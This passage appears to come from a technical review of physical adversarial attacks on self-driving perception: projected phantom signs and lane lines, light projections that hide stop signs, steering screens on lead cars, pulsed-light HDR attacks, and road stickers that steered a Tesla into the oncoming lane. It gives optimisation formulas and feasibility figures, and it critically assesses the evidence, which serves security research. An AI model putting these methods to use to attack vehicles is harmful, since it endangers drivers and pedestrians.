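The false steering target caused the largest average deviation, but the attack replaced the neural network's output before it reached the controller, so the neural network did not cause the deviation. The results varied so much between runs that the study does not mark the difference from normal driving as statistically significant. The delays and dropped frames imitated a network attack but were produced in the robot's own software, without any outside traffic.

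Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the robot's true position, so none of these figures shows how far it strayed from its path. Steering deviation can be misleading because it includes attempts to recover. After an attack pushes the robot off course, even a correct steering command differs from the usual one. The paper also states that PGD failed to converge in 3.2% of trials, which is impossible with ten trials of each attack, since a single failure would be 10%.

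### Computing a change before the next frame

An attack on a live feed has to produce a new change for each frame, which leaves 50 ms per frame at 20 frames per second. Zhou and colleagues saved time by starting from the previous frame's result, shifted to the lead vehicle's new position. A standard PGD-type attack limited to the five steps that fit into 50 ms caused collisions in 53.4% of their simulated runs, compared with 100% for their own method.

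In *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles*, Yoon and colleagues avoid running a full optimisation for every frame. Their method combines reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, with a generative network. It also accounts for the vehicle's movement, task and surroundings, which an attack on still images can ignore. Training in advance could make the attack fast enough for a live image stream. It is not established whether the attack works on a physical vehicle, so this report includes it only as a method.

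*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists a second paper by Yoon and colleagues, on learning when to use such image changes. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, their attack rarely caused a collision if it started at a random moment, which suggests that timing matters.

### How closely overlays matched real objects

The overlay tests by Shen and colleagues and by Lambertenghi and colleagues show how much a vehicle's behaviour changes just because an obstacle is virtual. These tests used no adversarial patterns, but in a test that did, researchers could attribute a change in behaviour to the pattern only if it were larger than the change caused by using a virtual obstacle.

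Lambertenghi and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to compare the paths their model car took in each type of test with the paths it took around real obstacles. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, from start to end, without either turning back. The table gives the average distance in metres.

| System and setting | Full simulation | Whole image replaced | Overlay |
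|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy course | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Camera network, difficult course | 3.25 | 3.55 | 0.30 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3.73 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| LiDAR stack, easy course | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| LiDAR stack, difficult course | 1.37 | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| LiDAR stack, unfamiliar room | 0.37 | Not tested | 0.15 |

The overlay came closest to reality in every row. The distances in the other columns are very large partly because some runs ended early, and a path that stops halfway is far from the end of a complete one. On the difficult course, the LiDAR stack hit the same obstacle in the overlay tests as in the real ones, though it left the lane at slightly different points. When Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced the whole image, the stack hit a different obstacle.

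Even the overlay paths differed from the real ones by 0.15 to 0.84 m, on tracks of only 4 by 4 m and 6 by 5 m. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation, since a car does not drive exactly the same path twice. The results do not include the distance between repeated real runs, which would show how large that variation is.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also drew virtual lane lines over the real ones and measured the gap between them. The average gap ranged from 1 to 17 pixels, depending on the line and the driving direction, and was generally largest on the right-hand side. In tests of painted-line attacks like those of Boloor and colleagues, the car may follow a misplaced virtual line off course even if the line has no adversarial effect.

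Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison outdoors with a street-legal two-seater. They ran the same obstacle-detection network on real frames and on matching frames with a virtual obstacle. The areas it marked as obstacles had an average IoU of 0.84, so the network found nearly the same shape in both. The colours matched less well, partly because the outdoor light had changed between the two sets of frames. The reported image error is equivalent to a typical difference of about 21 brightness levels out of 255, several times larger than the changes in Zhou and colleagues' attack. An overlay with errors this large could still represent a bold patch, but the errors might hide a faint pattern.

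Shen and colleagues also used their system to compare two ways of driving in 40 variations of dangerous situations. The table shows how often the car collided with a virtual object.

| Situation | Modular stack | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0% | 33% |
| Vehicle running a red light | 0% | 33% |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Pedestrian hidden until late | 96% | 58% |

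A human driver who watched the augmented video on a screen in the car collided with the hidden pedestrian in 8% of runs. The end-to-end network often braked too late, which it had rarely done when the researchers checked it on recordings. They suspect the delays in the moving car differed from those in training.

These collisions happened without any attack, which limits what an attack test could measure. The modular stack already hit the hidden pedestrian in 96% of runs, so an adversarial pattern on the pedestrian's clothes could hardly make the result worse. The stationary obstacle would be a much better test for that stack, because any collision would be new. A successful attack meant to make the car stop would be hard to recognize, because the modular stack often braked for obstacles that weren't there even without an attack.

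### Real cars with no measured response

According to the paper on *MetAdv*, the platform can test two small laboratory robots and several commercial cars, including models from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed. The paper gives no speeds, numbers of runs, unattacked baselines, deviations or other measurements for any of them. It describes the platform's lowest layer as a link that passes control commands from the simulation to a physical vehicle. A car connected this way might only copy what the simulated car does. The test would then not involve the car's own camera and driving software, or show how the car responds to altered images.

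The platform can also record how often a human driver takes over from the driving software, along with the driver's brain activity and eye movements. Takeovers could be a useful measure of an attack's effect if researchers also counted them in normal driving. The paper gives no results for any of these measurements either.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a full-size car, an Audi Q8 driving through three city junctions. The car's perception software summarised the scene as 97 numbers, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and the positions of nearby vehicles. The attacks slightly changed these numbers, not the camera images, before a network used them to predict the car's path. Without an attack, the predicted end point was less than 0.08 m off. The FGSM attack increased the error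 by 1.8 to 2.9 m, and the PGD attack increased it by up to nearly 8 m.

These predictions never reached the car's controls, so the car did not move off its path. The 8 m is a prediction error in an open-loop test. In Wong and colleagues' simulations, a controller or a GPS rule overrode similar false paths. The attack also assumes that someone can change the scene summary directly. A pattern seen through a camera might not produce the same combination of small errors.

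### From a slow robot to a road car

Small vehicles are useful for checking whether an error persists with real sensors, delays and motors. They can also reproduce a full-size car's exposure to a pattern, if exposure is measured in frames. A robot that approaches a sign from 2 m away at 1 m/s, with a camera running at 30 frames per second, records 60 frames. A car that approaches from 40 m at 50 km/h, with a camera running at 20 frames per second, records about 58. A tracker that drops an object after a fixed number of missed frames would have about the same opportunity to lose the sign in both cases.

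Braking distance scales differently. With a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs about 16 m to stop, or 40% of its approach, while the robot needs about 8 cm, or 4%. If a pattern hides an obstacle until the vehicle has covered three quarters of the distance, the robot can easily stop in the remaining 50 cm, but the car can't stop in the remaining 10 m. Tests with a small, slow vehicle can therefore make an attack that works only at long range look harmless.

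Steering errors also have milder effects at low speed. Lambertenghi and colleagues' model car drove at about 0.6 m/s, and even on a bend with a radius of 1.14 m its sideways acceleration was only about 0.3 m/s². A road car at 20 m/s has the same sideways acceleration on a bend with a radius of more than 1 km, which is almost straight. Tests at such low speeds cannot show what happens when a sudden steering error makes tyres slip or a car's weight shift. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their platform may not capture the effects of suspension and weight distribution. The Yahboom robot is even less like a car, because its wheels let it move in any direction, including sideways.

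A small robot is not necessarily a better substitute when it drives faster. Nguyen and colleagues' vehicles became less stable above 3 m/s even without an attack, which made the effects of the attacks harder to distinguish. Using a larger vehicle doesn't solve the problem if it drives slowly, and Shen and colleagues' modular stack drove their two-seater at only 2 m/s.

Small vehicles can also make attacks look more dangerous than they are. Nguyen and colleagues' robot had one camera, no second sensor to check it against, and no tracker or emergency braking system. It steered directly towards the point the network predicted. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to vehicles that combine several sensors or use different controllers.

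Zhou and colleagues' Lexus had realistic weight, brakes and tyres, and it drove faster than any of the small vehicles. But their collision test used only one car, one version of OpenPilot and a plastic dummy. They say it is uncertain whether closed systems such as Tesla Autopilot or Cadillac Super Cruise are vulnerable to the same attack, and that extra safety checks in production cars could make the attack less effective.

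## Projected light and screens in the real scene

A projector or a screen can put a changing image into the real scene. Unlike an overlay, this image passes through the camera's lens, sensor and image processing. The attacker needs no access to the vehicle, but the image must be bright enough to show up in the existing light. Other attacks shine light directly into the camera.

### What added light can change

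Lumens measure the total visible light that a projector emits, and lux measure how many lumens fall on each square metre. If a projector spreads $\Phi$ lumens over an area $A$, it adds

$$E_p = \frac{\Phi}{A}$$

lux to the surface. A projector of 3,000 lumens that covers 2 square metres adds 1,500 lux. In daylight of 10,000 lux, that makes the surface only 15% brighter. On a street lit by 10 lux at night, the projector adds 150 times the existing light.

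For each colour channel $k$ (red, green or blue), the camera records a signal of roughly

$$I_k \propto t\,\rho_k\,(E_{a,k} + E_{p,k}),$$

where $t$ is the exposure time, $\rho_k$ is the share of that colour that the surface reflects, $E_{a,k}$ is the ambient light and $E_{p,k}$ the projected light. Since $E_{p,k}$ cannot be negative, a projector can add light but never remove it. The darkest part of a projected pattern is just the surface as the ambient light shows it. Unlit areas can still turn darker in the camera image if the bright projection makes the camera shorten its exposure.

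Cameras store brightness on a compressed scale, so the 15% increase in light raises pixel values by less than 15%. With a typical conversion, a pixel at level 150 out of 255 would rise to about 160. Kurakin and colleagues tested similarly faint changes, many of which no longer fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed. At night, the projected light can instead be too strong, overexposing the surface and washing out the pattern.

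The colour of the surface also limits what an attacker can do with projected light. The red part of a stop sign reflects little green or blue, so even strong blue light leaves it reddish. The white letters reflect all three colours, so they can take on almost any tint. Printed stickers avoid this limit because they cover the original colour.

### Signs and lane lines made of light

The simplest projection attack shows the camera an ordinary picture of something that is not there. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) call such pictures phantoms in *Phantom of the ADAS*. They tested two commercial systems: the Mobileye 630, an add-on that warns drivers, and the Tesla Model X, which could brake and steer by itself. The attacker does not have to optimise a phantom against a particular network, because the detector recognises a picture of a stop sign as a stop sign, as it was trained to, and does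 not distinguish a real sign from light on a flat surface.

The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS* describes two ways an attacker can present a phantom without being at the scene. The attacker can use a drone that carries a small projector, or hack a digital billboard over the internet. The billboard can show a road sign for a moment inside an ordinary advertisement, and drivers could easily miss it or take it for part of the advert.

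Sources disagree on how long an image must be shown to fool the Tesla. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* gives about 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye system and 400 for the Tesla. But Nassi and colleagues report on their project page that a stop sign shown on a billboard for 125 milliseconds made the Tesla stop in the middle of the road. In one filmed test of this kind, the sign was on the screen for 500 milliseconds. The longer figures seem to be safer estimates for the Tesla, though the threshold may have varied with the software and the image.

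At 60 km/h, a car travels only 2.1 m in 125 milliseconds and 6.7 m in 400 milliseconds. At 20 frames per second, a phantom shown for 125 milliseconds would appear in two or three frames, and one shown for 400 milliseconds would appear in eight. A driving system could be set to react only to objects that appear for longer, but it would then react later to real pedestrians too. Making an object appear is also easier in this respect than hiding one, because a phantom only has to last until the system treats it as real, while an attack that hides a stop sign has to work for most of the approach.

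Phantoms can also affect steering. According to JNS's news report on the work, *Israeli cyber experts manage to fool autonomous vehicle systems with phantom images*, a drone projected lane markings onto a road, and the Tesla's autopilot followed them into the opposite lane. Projected lines also changed the steering of Nguyen and colleagues' small robot.

The Model X in these tests reacted to the projected object even though it had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have revealed that the object had no depth. How the car combined the sensor readings is not public. The results apply to hardware and software from 2020, but they are among the few in this field in which a commercial car acted on a false image in the real scene. A later section covers detectors that try to distinguish phantoms from real objects.

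### Hiding a real stop sign with projected colours

In *SLAP*, first released in July 2020, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues used a projector to create an adversarial example in the stricter sense. They computed a pattern of coloured light that, when projected onto a real stop sign, prevents a network from recognising it. Unlike a sticker, the projection can be switched on for one vehicle and then off, leaving no trace.

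The non-printability score used for printed patches was of little help, because the colour that a camera records depends on the sign, the ambient light, the projector and the exposure. To measure this relationship, Lovisotto and colleagues projected 27 plain colours onto the sign one after another, filmed the results, and trained a small neural network $P$ to predict the recorded colour from the surface colour and the projected colour. They returned to the unlit sign between colours because the camera needed several frames to settle after each change.

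They then looked for the projected image $w$ that solves

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{b,m}\Big[J\big(f(b + m\cdot P(x,w))\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\|P(x,w)-x\|_p + \mathrm{TV}(w).$$

Here $x$ is the unlit sign, $b$ is a random road background, and $m$ is a random change of size, angle and position. $J$ measures how confidently the network $f$ still detects a stop sign. The second term limits the visible change, and the third is the smoothness penalty used in printed attacks. The method is expectation over transformation, with a measured model of light replacing the model of ink.

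For the main test, they filmed the sign indoors from 1 to 12 m away and up to 30 degrees to either side. Lamps set the ambient light level, and the projector at full strength added about 800 lux of white light. The table gives the share of frames in which each network failed to recognise the sign under an attack computed for that network.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
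|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are object detectors that search the whole frame. The other two models are sign classifiers that received an image already cropped to the sign. In the paper's results on defences, the two classifiers' undefended rates at 600 lux are somewhat higher, at 12.8% and 69.1%, but both sets of figures show a steep decline.

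Brighter ambient light weakens projection attacks largely because it dilutes the projected colour. If the projector shines only red light on a sign's white letters to make them resemble the red background, the camera's red channel is $1 + E_p/E_a$ times the green, where $E_p$ is the projected illuminance and $E_a$ the ambient. This ratio is 7.7 at 120 lux of ambient light and 2.3 at 600, so the letters turn from deep red to pink. Cameras also shorten their exposure as the scene gets brighter. The one that Lovisotto and colleagues used to measure colours went from 33 to 9 milliseconds between those two levels, so it recorded only about a quarter as much of the same projected light.

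Daylight almost entirely rules out the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues put a sunny day at about 18,000 lux, to which 800 lux from a projector would add less than 5%. They consider the attack feasible when ambient light is below about 400 lux, roughly the level at sunrise or sunset on a clear day. Distance also limits the attack, because the projected light per square metre falls with the square of the projector's distance. They calculate that even an expensive 12,000-lumen projector would have to be within about 13 m of the sign to match the light in their test.

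They also tried the attack on a private road shortly before sunset, with about 120 lux falling on the sign. A car approached at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on, and a phone inside filmed the sign from 18 m to about 7 m away. Both classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and both detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The researchers reused the patterns computed indoors, so an attacker might be able to prepare patterns in advance for different light levels.

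The networks processed the video but did not control the car. At 15 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops within 1.5 m, so a driving system could still have stopped in time if it had recognised the sign in the last few metres, which the camera did not record. At 50 km/h, the car would need about 16 m, and the filmed stretch would include most of the distance that matters for stopping in time.

Transfer to other networks depended on the light and the kind of network. At 120 lux, patterns computed for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames, and patterns for YOLOv3 hid it from Mask R-CNN in 73.4%. Patterns made for the detectors succeeded against the two sign classifiers in 0 to 21.5% of frames. With either detector's pattern, Google's commercial image-recognition service missed the sign in every tested frame at 120 lux, but in only 17 to 24% at 600 lux. These tests used only frames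 from within 6 m, because the service missed most unaltered signs further away. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the attack with a sign with no projection, so some of the effect in dim light may have come from strong coloured light in general rather than the computed pattern. Projecting plain light of equal strength would help separate the two, as plain squares did in the sticker tests by D'Urso and colleagues.

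### Changes of viewpoint

A solid object's appearance changes more with viewpoint than a flat sign's, which changes mainly in perspective. Light projected onto the side of a solid object may be hidden from one camera and visible to another, and a glossy surface reflects more light towards some viewpoints than others. Earlier methods that tried to keep projections faint modelled a single fixed camera, so their patterns often failed when the camera moved.

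Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, a paper dated November 2026, address this by computing one projection for many views. They first photograph the object from 18 positions under several projected images. From these photographs they build a model of the scene out of many small, soft-edged discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. Each disc has a position, a colour and a roughness, so the model can predict how any projection will look from any of the positions. The attack then minimises

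$$L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k\, z_k\big(\hat I_{x',v}\big),$$

where $\hat I_{x',v}$ is the predicted image of projection $x'$ from viewpoint $v$, $z_k$ is the score that classifier $k$ gives to the correct label, and $\omega_k$ is that classifier's weight. Whenever the pattern fools all the classifiers from all the views and has used up its allowance of visible change, the next step makes it fainter instead.

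Han and colleagues tested five indoor scenes, each from 20 new viewpoints and with three image classifiers. The projections caused a wrong label in 74.9% of cases and a specific wrong label, chosen in advance, in 32.0%. The best results from two earlier methods were 58.3% and 18.8%, respectively. The first measure can slightly overstate the attack's effect because they define the correct label as the one a classifier gives most often across views of the unattacked scene. A view that already produced a different label without the attack would therefore count as a success.

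The number of views used in the computation made a large difference. This test used three other scenes, so its rates cannot be compared with the 74.9%.

| Views used | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

The result is limited evidence about attacks on vehicles, because the experiments included no vehicle or driving network. In the one scene for which Han and colleagues list the test positions, the camera stood up to 57 degrees to the side but always 0.63 to 0.75 m away. The test therefore barely varied the distance, as was also true of Athalye and colleagues' test of their turtle. The method also needs a stationary object and 45 minutes to an hour of computation per scene, and slight movement of the object can ruin the alignment. It worked poorly on dark surfaces,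 which absorb the projected light, and on complex shapes such as a leafy plant.

### Screens that change as the vehicle moves

A screen produces its own light, so the colour of the surface behind it does not matter, although sunlight can still wash out the picture or reflect off the glass. The billboards that von Stein and colleagues simulated used a single pattern, but a video billboard could show a different one at each stage of the vehicle's approach if the attacker knows where the vehicle is. The advertisements in the phantom tests did not need this timing, because one brief appearance of a sign was enough.

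A screen mounted on another vehicle can travel with its target, as in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*. This removes much of the problem of distance. With the camera from the earlier examples ($f = 1200$), a screen 1.5 m wide that stays 12 m ahead always spans about 150 pixels.

JackZebra, the system described in *Beyond Crash* (2026), uses a screen on the back of a lead car to take a vehicle to a different destination without causing a crash. Before the drive, it computes a small set of patterns, each of which should make the driving network steer at a particular angle to the left or right, or go straight. Each pattern $\delta$ solves

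$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\; L\Big(y^*,\, f\big((V+\delta_b)\odot(1-m) + \delta\odot m,\; S+\delta_s\big)\Big).$$

$V$ is the camera image, $m$ marks the screen's area in it, and $S$ contains other inputs such as the navigation target. $L$ measures how far the network's output is from the attacker's intended path $y^*$. The inner maximisation searches for limited changes to the background ($\delta_b$) and to the other inputs ($\delta_s$) that weaken the pattern most, and the outer minimisation strengthens the pattern against them. Unlike expectation over transformation, this method optimises the pattern for the least favourable conditions.

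During the drive, a rear-facing camera on the lead car estimates the target's position and heading. If the target drifts to the left of the attacker's intended route, the system shows a pattern that steers it to the right. This loop works much like the target's own steering controller, but it acts by changing the target's camera input. The screen goes blank at red lights and stop signs so that the target stops as it normally would.

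In CARLA, JackZebra brought its target to within about 6 m of the chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving models, TCP and SimLingo, the second of which also processes language. Across the two models, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 runs on routes with one intersection, but in only 20 of 26 on longer routes with three. In a separate test of one route under 14 combinations of weather and light, three caused problems for the attack. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two, and in the third a low sun reflected off the back of the lead car and changed the pattern's colours.

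The high success on TCP is surprising, because Wong and colleagues found that a GPS rule blocked their steering attack on the same agent. The versions of TCP may differ, and it matters whether that rule was active. The lead car itself may also have influenced the results, since a driving model may tend to follow a vehicle that stays directly in front of it. Measuring this influence would require runs with a blank screen. The target's steering changed in the intended direction after 73% of pattern changes with SimLingo and about 78% with TCP. This is some evidence that the patterns had an effect, since otherwise one would expect a figure nearer half.

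The physical test took place indoors with two Donkey Cars, which are small hobby robot cars. TCP ran on a separate computer, received the rear car's camera images over Wi-Fi and returned steering commands. A phone on the back of the front car displayed the patterns. The rear car's instruction was always to go straight.

| Setting | Pattern shown | Average steering angle |
|---|---|---|
| First room | None | +1.4° |
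| | Left | −20.5° |
| | Straight | −5.3° |
| | Right | +13.1° |
| Second room | None | +0.3° |
| | Right | +10.0° |
| | Straight | +0.2° |

Negative angles are to the left. The change of sign in the first room is good evidence that the screen's content affected the steering, because the phone was in front of the car throughout. In that room, the straight pattern did not fully cancel the earlier left turn. The steering moved in the intended direction 83.3% of the time in the first room and always in the second, but the paper does not state how many runs these figures represent.

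The front car played its patterns in a fixed order, so the physical test did not include the feedback loop that corrected the target's course in simulation. The test also had no intersection or alternative destination. The result is evidence that a screen can steer a small camera-guided car for several seconds, but only the simulations tested whether it can redirect a whole journey.

### Light sent into the camera

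An attacker can also change the light on its way into the lens. EvilEye places a transparent display directly in front of the camera. The display moves with the vehicle, and its effect does not depend on the colour of any sign. A display that close to the lens is far out of focus, so it can add soft areas of colour but not a sharp picture. The attack physically changes the image, but the attacker has to attach the device to the vehicle, which is almost as demanding as tampering with the camera.

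L-HAWK combines a printed patch with a laser. The patch is designed to cause an error only when laser light reaches the camera, so an attacker could target one vehicle while others pass the same patch safely. The attack's reported average success rate is 91.9% at 50 m. Lasers can work at such distances because their beams spread very little, unlike the light from a projector. But the narrow beam has to stay on a small lens while the vehicle moves and vibrates, and an error in the vision model does not necessarily cause an error in driving.

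Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed at the step in which many cameras merge several successive exposures, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Long exposures capture detail in shadows and short ones in bright areas. The merging assumes that the light stays constant in the meantime. The attack, called FLASH, breaks this assumption with a rapidly pulsing lamp. The extra light that exposure $b$ receives is

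$$Q_b = E_f \int_{W_b} p(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $E_f$ is the lamp's strength at the camera, $W_b$ the period during which the exposure is open, and $p(\tau)$ is 1 while the lamp is on and 0 while it is off.

Suppose the lamp is on for a tenth of the time. A long exposure that spans many pulses receives about a tenth of the light it would get from a constant lamp. A very short exposure may fall within a pulse and receive the full amount, or between pulses and receive none. The relative brightness of the exposures then no longer matches their lengths, and the merged picture can be too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The attacker does not need to know how the camera merges its exposures, but cannot choose which error occurs. Sensors that capture the whole range of brightness in a single exposure should be much less affected.

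Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras in a dim room, with the lamp 2 m away. They compared FLASH with a constant light of matching brightness and with a lamp that flashed at random frequencies. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker under FLASH than under constant light, and a quarter were at least 80% darker than under random flashing. On a home security camera, about a third of the frames were that much darker in each comparison. None of the other four HDR cameras produced severely darker frames than under constant light, and three produced much brighter ones.

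The seventh camera took single exposures without HDR, yet 27 to 30% of its frames lost at least half their brightness compared with the two controls, so pulsed light can evidently disturb a camera in ways that don't involve HDR merging. Losses of 80% or more were much rarer on that camera, at 1 to 6% of frames, which supports the view that merging exposures makes the worst failures more likely.

As with projectors, the effect mostly disappears in bright surroundings. In simulations with the strongest lamp 4 m away, the picture lost 80% of its brightness at night and changed by 3.5% during the day. On the iPhone, the typical change fell from about 60 brightness levels in darkness to 6 levels at 27 lux. The effect also weakened with distance and when the lamp pointed away from the camera.

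The only test with a vehicle used a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked car. The lamp was 3 m directly in front of the camera. In 23 of 100 frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and the contrast between the cone and its background fell by up to 90.8%. The areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare and flare nearby. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but it showed neither under FLASH.

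In the parked-car test, the lamp was off during the control runs. A constant lamp of equal brightness might have produced some of the same glare and also made the path disappear. Domeke and colleagues did not observe OpenPilot's internal calculations and do not claim that its detection or planning failed. Because the car never moved, a missing path on the display could mean either a harmless refusal to engage or a dangerous loss of control.

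## Printed patches and markings tried on real vehicles

Printed stickers and signs work in daylight, when most projectors are too weak, and they stay in place after the attacker has left. Several research groups have tested them on production cars. In most of these tests, the researchers recorded only what appeared on the dashboard, but in one, the car steered itself into the oncoming lane.

### Road markings that a Tesla followed

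*Too Good to Be Safe*, by Jing, Tang and colleagues, reports tests on a Tesla Model S running Autopilot software from 2018. Five of the eight researchers worked at Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Their attack exploited the car's lane detector, which was so sensitive that it accepted marks on the road as a lane line even when a driver would hardly notice them.

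The researchers did not know the network's parameters, but they had the car. They found where its software stored the camera image before lane detection and the lane image afterwards. They could then draw a mark into the camera image, run the car's own network on it and read the result, which makes this a query-based attack. They scored each mark $x$ by

$$S(x) = \frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{mark}}(x)},$$

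where $V_{\text{lane}}$ adds up the network's confidence over the pixels of the false line, and $V_{\text{mark}}$ adds up how much the mark brightened the camera image. A high score means that a faint mark produced a strong false line. Because $x$ described the mark by its size and position on the road, the researchers could reproduce the best marks with stickers.

The search found a mark that worked in each of five scenes, but the scores ranged from 108 to 579. The two scenes with clean ground and no distracting objects scored highest, and the only scene with dirty ground scored lowest. Jing and colleagues then put white stickers on a road, drove towards them and logged the lane detector's output. The detector reported the false line in both bright and dark surroundings, though less strongly when the stickers lay at an angle to the car's path.

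The driving test took place at a crossroads, where the real lane lines stop. The car was steering itself at an average of more than 40 km/h. It followed the false line 5.1 m to the side and continued in the oncoming lane, without any human input. The paper describes only one such drive, with no success rate and no comparison drive through the same crossroads without stickers. The location helped the attack, because the car had no real line to follow instead. Sato and colleagues' simulated road patch, by contrast, worked with the real lane lines in view.

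Jing and colleagues argue that a driver would have had no time to intervene, because by their calculation the car moved the 5.1 m in 0.918 seconds, and drivers take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. But that figure assumes the car was already heading 30 degrees away from its lane at 40 km/h. A car that starts out straight would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² to do the same, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 3 m/s², already a sharp swerve, it would take about 1.8 seconds. An alert driver might therefore have started to correct the steering, though perhaps not before the car had crossed into the other lane.

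In its reply, Tesla confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour in auto-steer mode and stressed that drivers must still pay full attention. It did not mention any plan for a fix.

### Speed-limit signs missing from the dashboard

Many cars use a camera to read traffic signs and display them to the driver. Some, including Teslas, can also respond to the signs automatically. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. Altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's perception system in real driving conditions, even though the attackers did not know its parameters. The paper does not claim that the signs changed how the car drove.

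Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, computed their patterns against a YOLOv5 detector they had trained themselves. They added blur and reduced resolution to expectation over transformation, to imitate a camera in a moving car. Their attacks had four goals: to hide a sign, to make the detector report a sign that was not there, to have a sign misread as any other sign, and to have it misread as one particular sign. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack succeeded. The YOLOv5 frames come from a car travelling at 20 to 30 km/h. The results for the other two detectors measure how well the same patterns transferred, and come from a separate test in which the patterns were viewed from straight ahead.

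| Goal | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 96.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Create a false sign | 60.5% | 54.7% | 19.7% |
| Any wrong sign | 90.5% | 99.8% | 47.8% |
| One chosen wrong sign | 92.9% | 58.6% | 0% |

Patterns that hide a sign transferred well between detectors, probably because they only have to suppress the features that a detector uses to recognize the sign. A pattern that makes a detector report a specific different sign must also imitate that sign's features, and detectors differ more in how they represent those features.

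None of these rates applies to a production car. Jia and colleagues tested one separately, an unnamed new 2021 model whose system recognised only speed-limit signs and displayed the limit after the car had passed the sign. They drove it past two altered 40 signs, one designed to go undetected and one to be misread. The dashboard did not show the correct limit either time. The researchers call this result potentially life-threatening, but they measured only the display. They also tried each attack on the car only once, as they later confirmed to another research group.

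### Thirty combinations on four production cars

The same group, Wang, Xie and colleagues, ran the largest test of this kind in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they name five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not reveal which four they tested. The cars are labelled C1 to C4. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised speed-limit signs, and C2 recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign.

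Wang and colleagues tested three hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: a detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and the one by Jia and colleagues. Nobody had published working code for any of them, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. Against the detectors used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor reconstruction is therefore unlikely to explain later failures.

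The researchers computed each attack against two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairs of car and sign made 30 combinations. They tested each three times on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph from about 50 m away. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign before the car passed it. An attack on a speed limit succeeded if the limit was missing from the dashboard when the car passed the sign. These tests, too, measured the display and not the car's driving. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs correctly in every run.

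| Attack | Transfer rate in original paper | Stop sign, C1 | Stop sign, C2 | Speed limit, C2 to C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, and both worked in all three runs. They were the first attack computed on Faster R-CNN and the second computed on YOLOv5. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest published transfer rate and had apparently fooled a production car, but it failed on all four cars tested.

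The 6.67% is an average over the combinations that the researchers chose, not the probability that a given car will miss an altered sign. Results differed greatly between cars. Two of the six altered stop signs worked every time on C2, while none did on C1.

Three runs per combination also leave the true success rate very uncertain. If the runs are independent, three failures are compatible with a rate as high as about 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues reply that the car has many chances to detect the sign during each run, so three identical outcomes are stronger evidence than they seem. Testing one car already took more than two hours, and with many more runs the daylight would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

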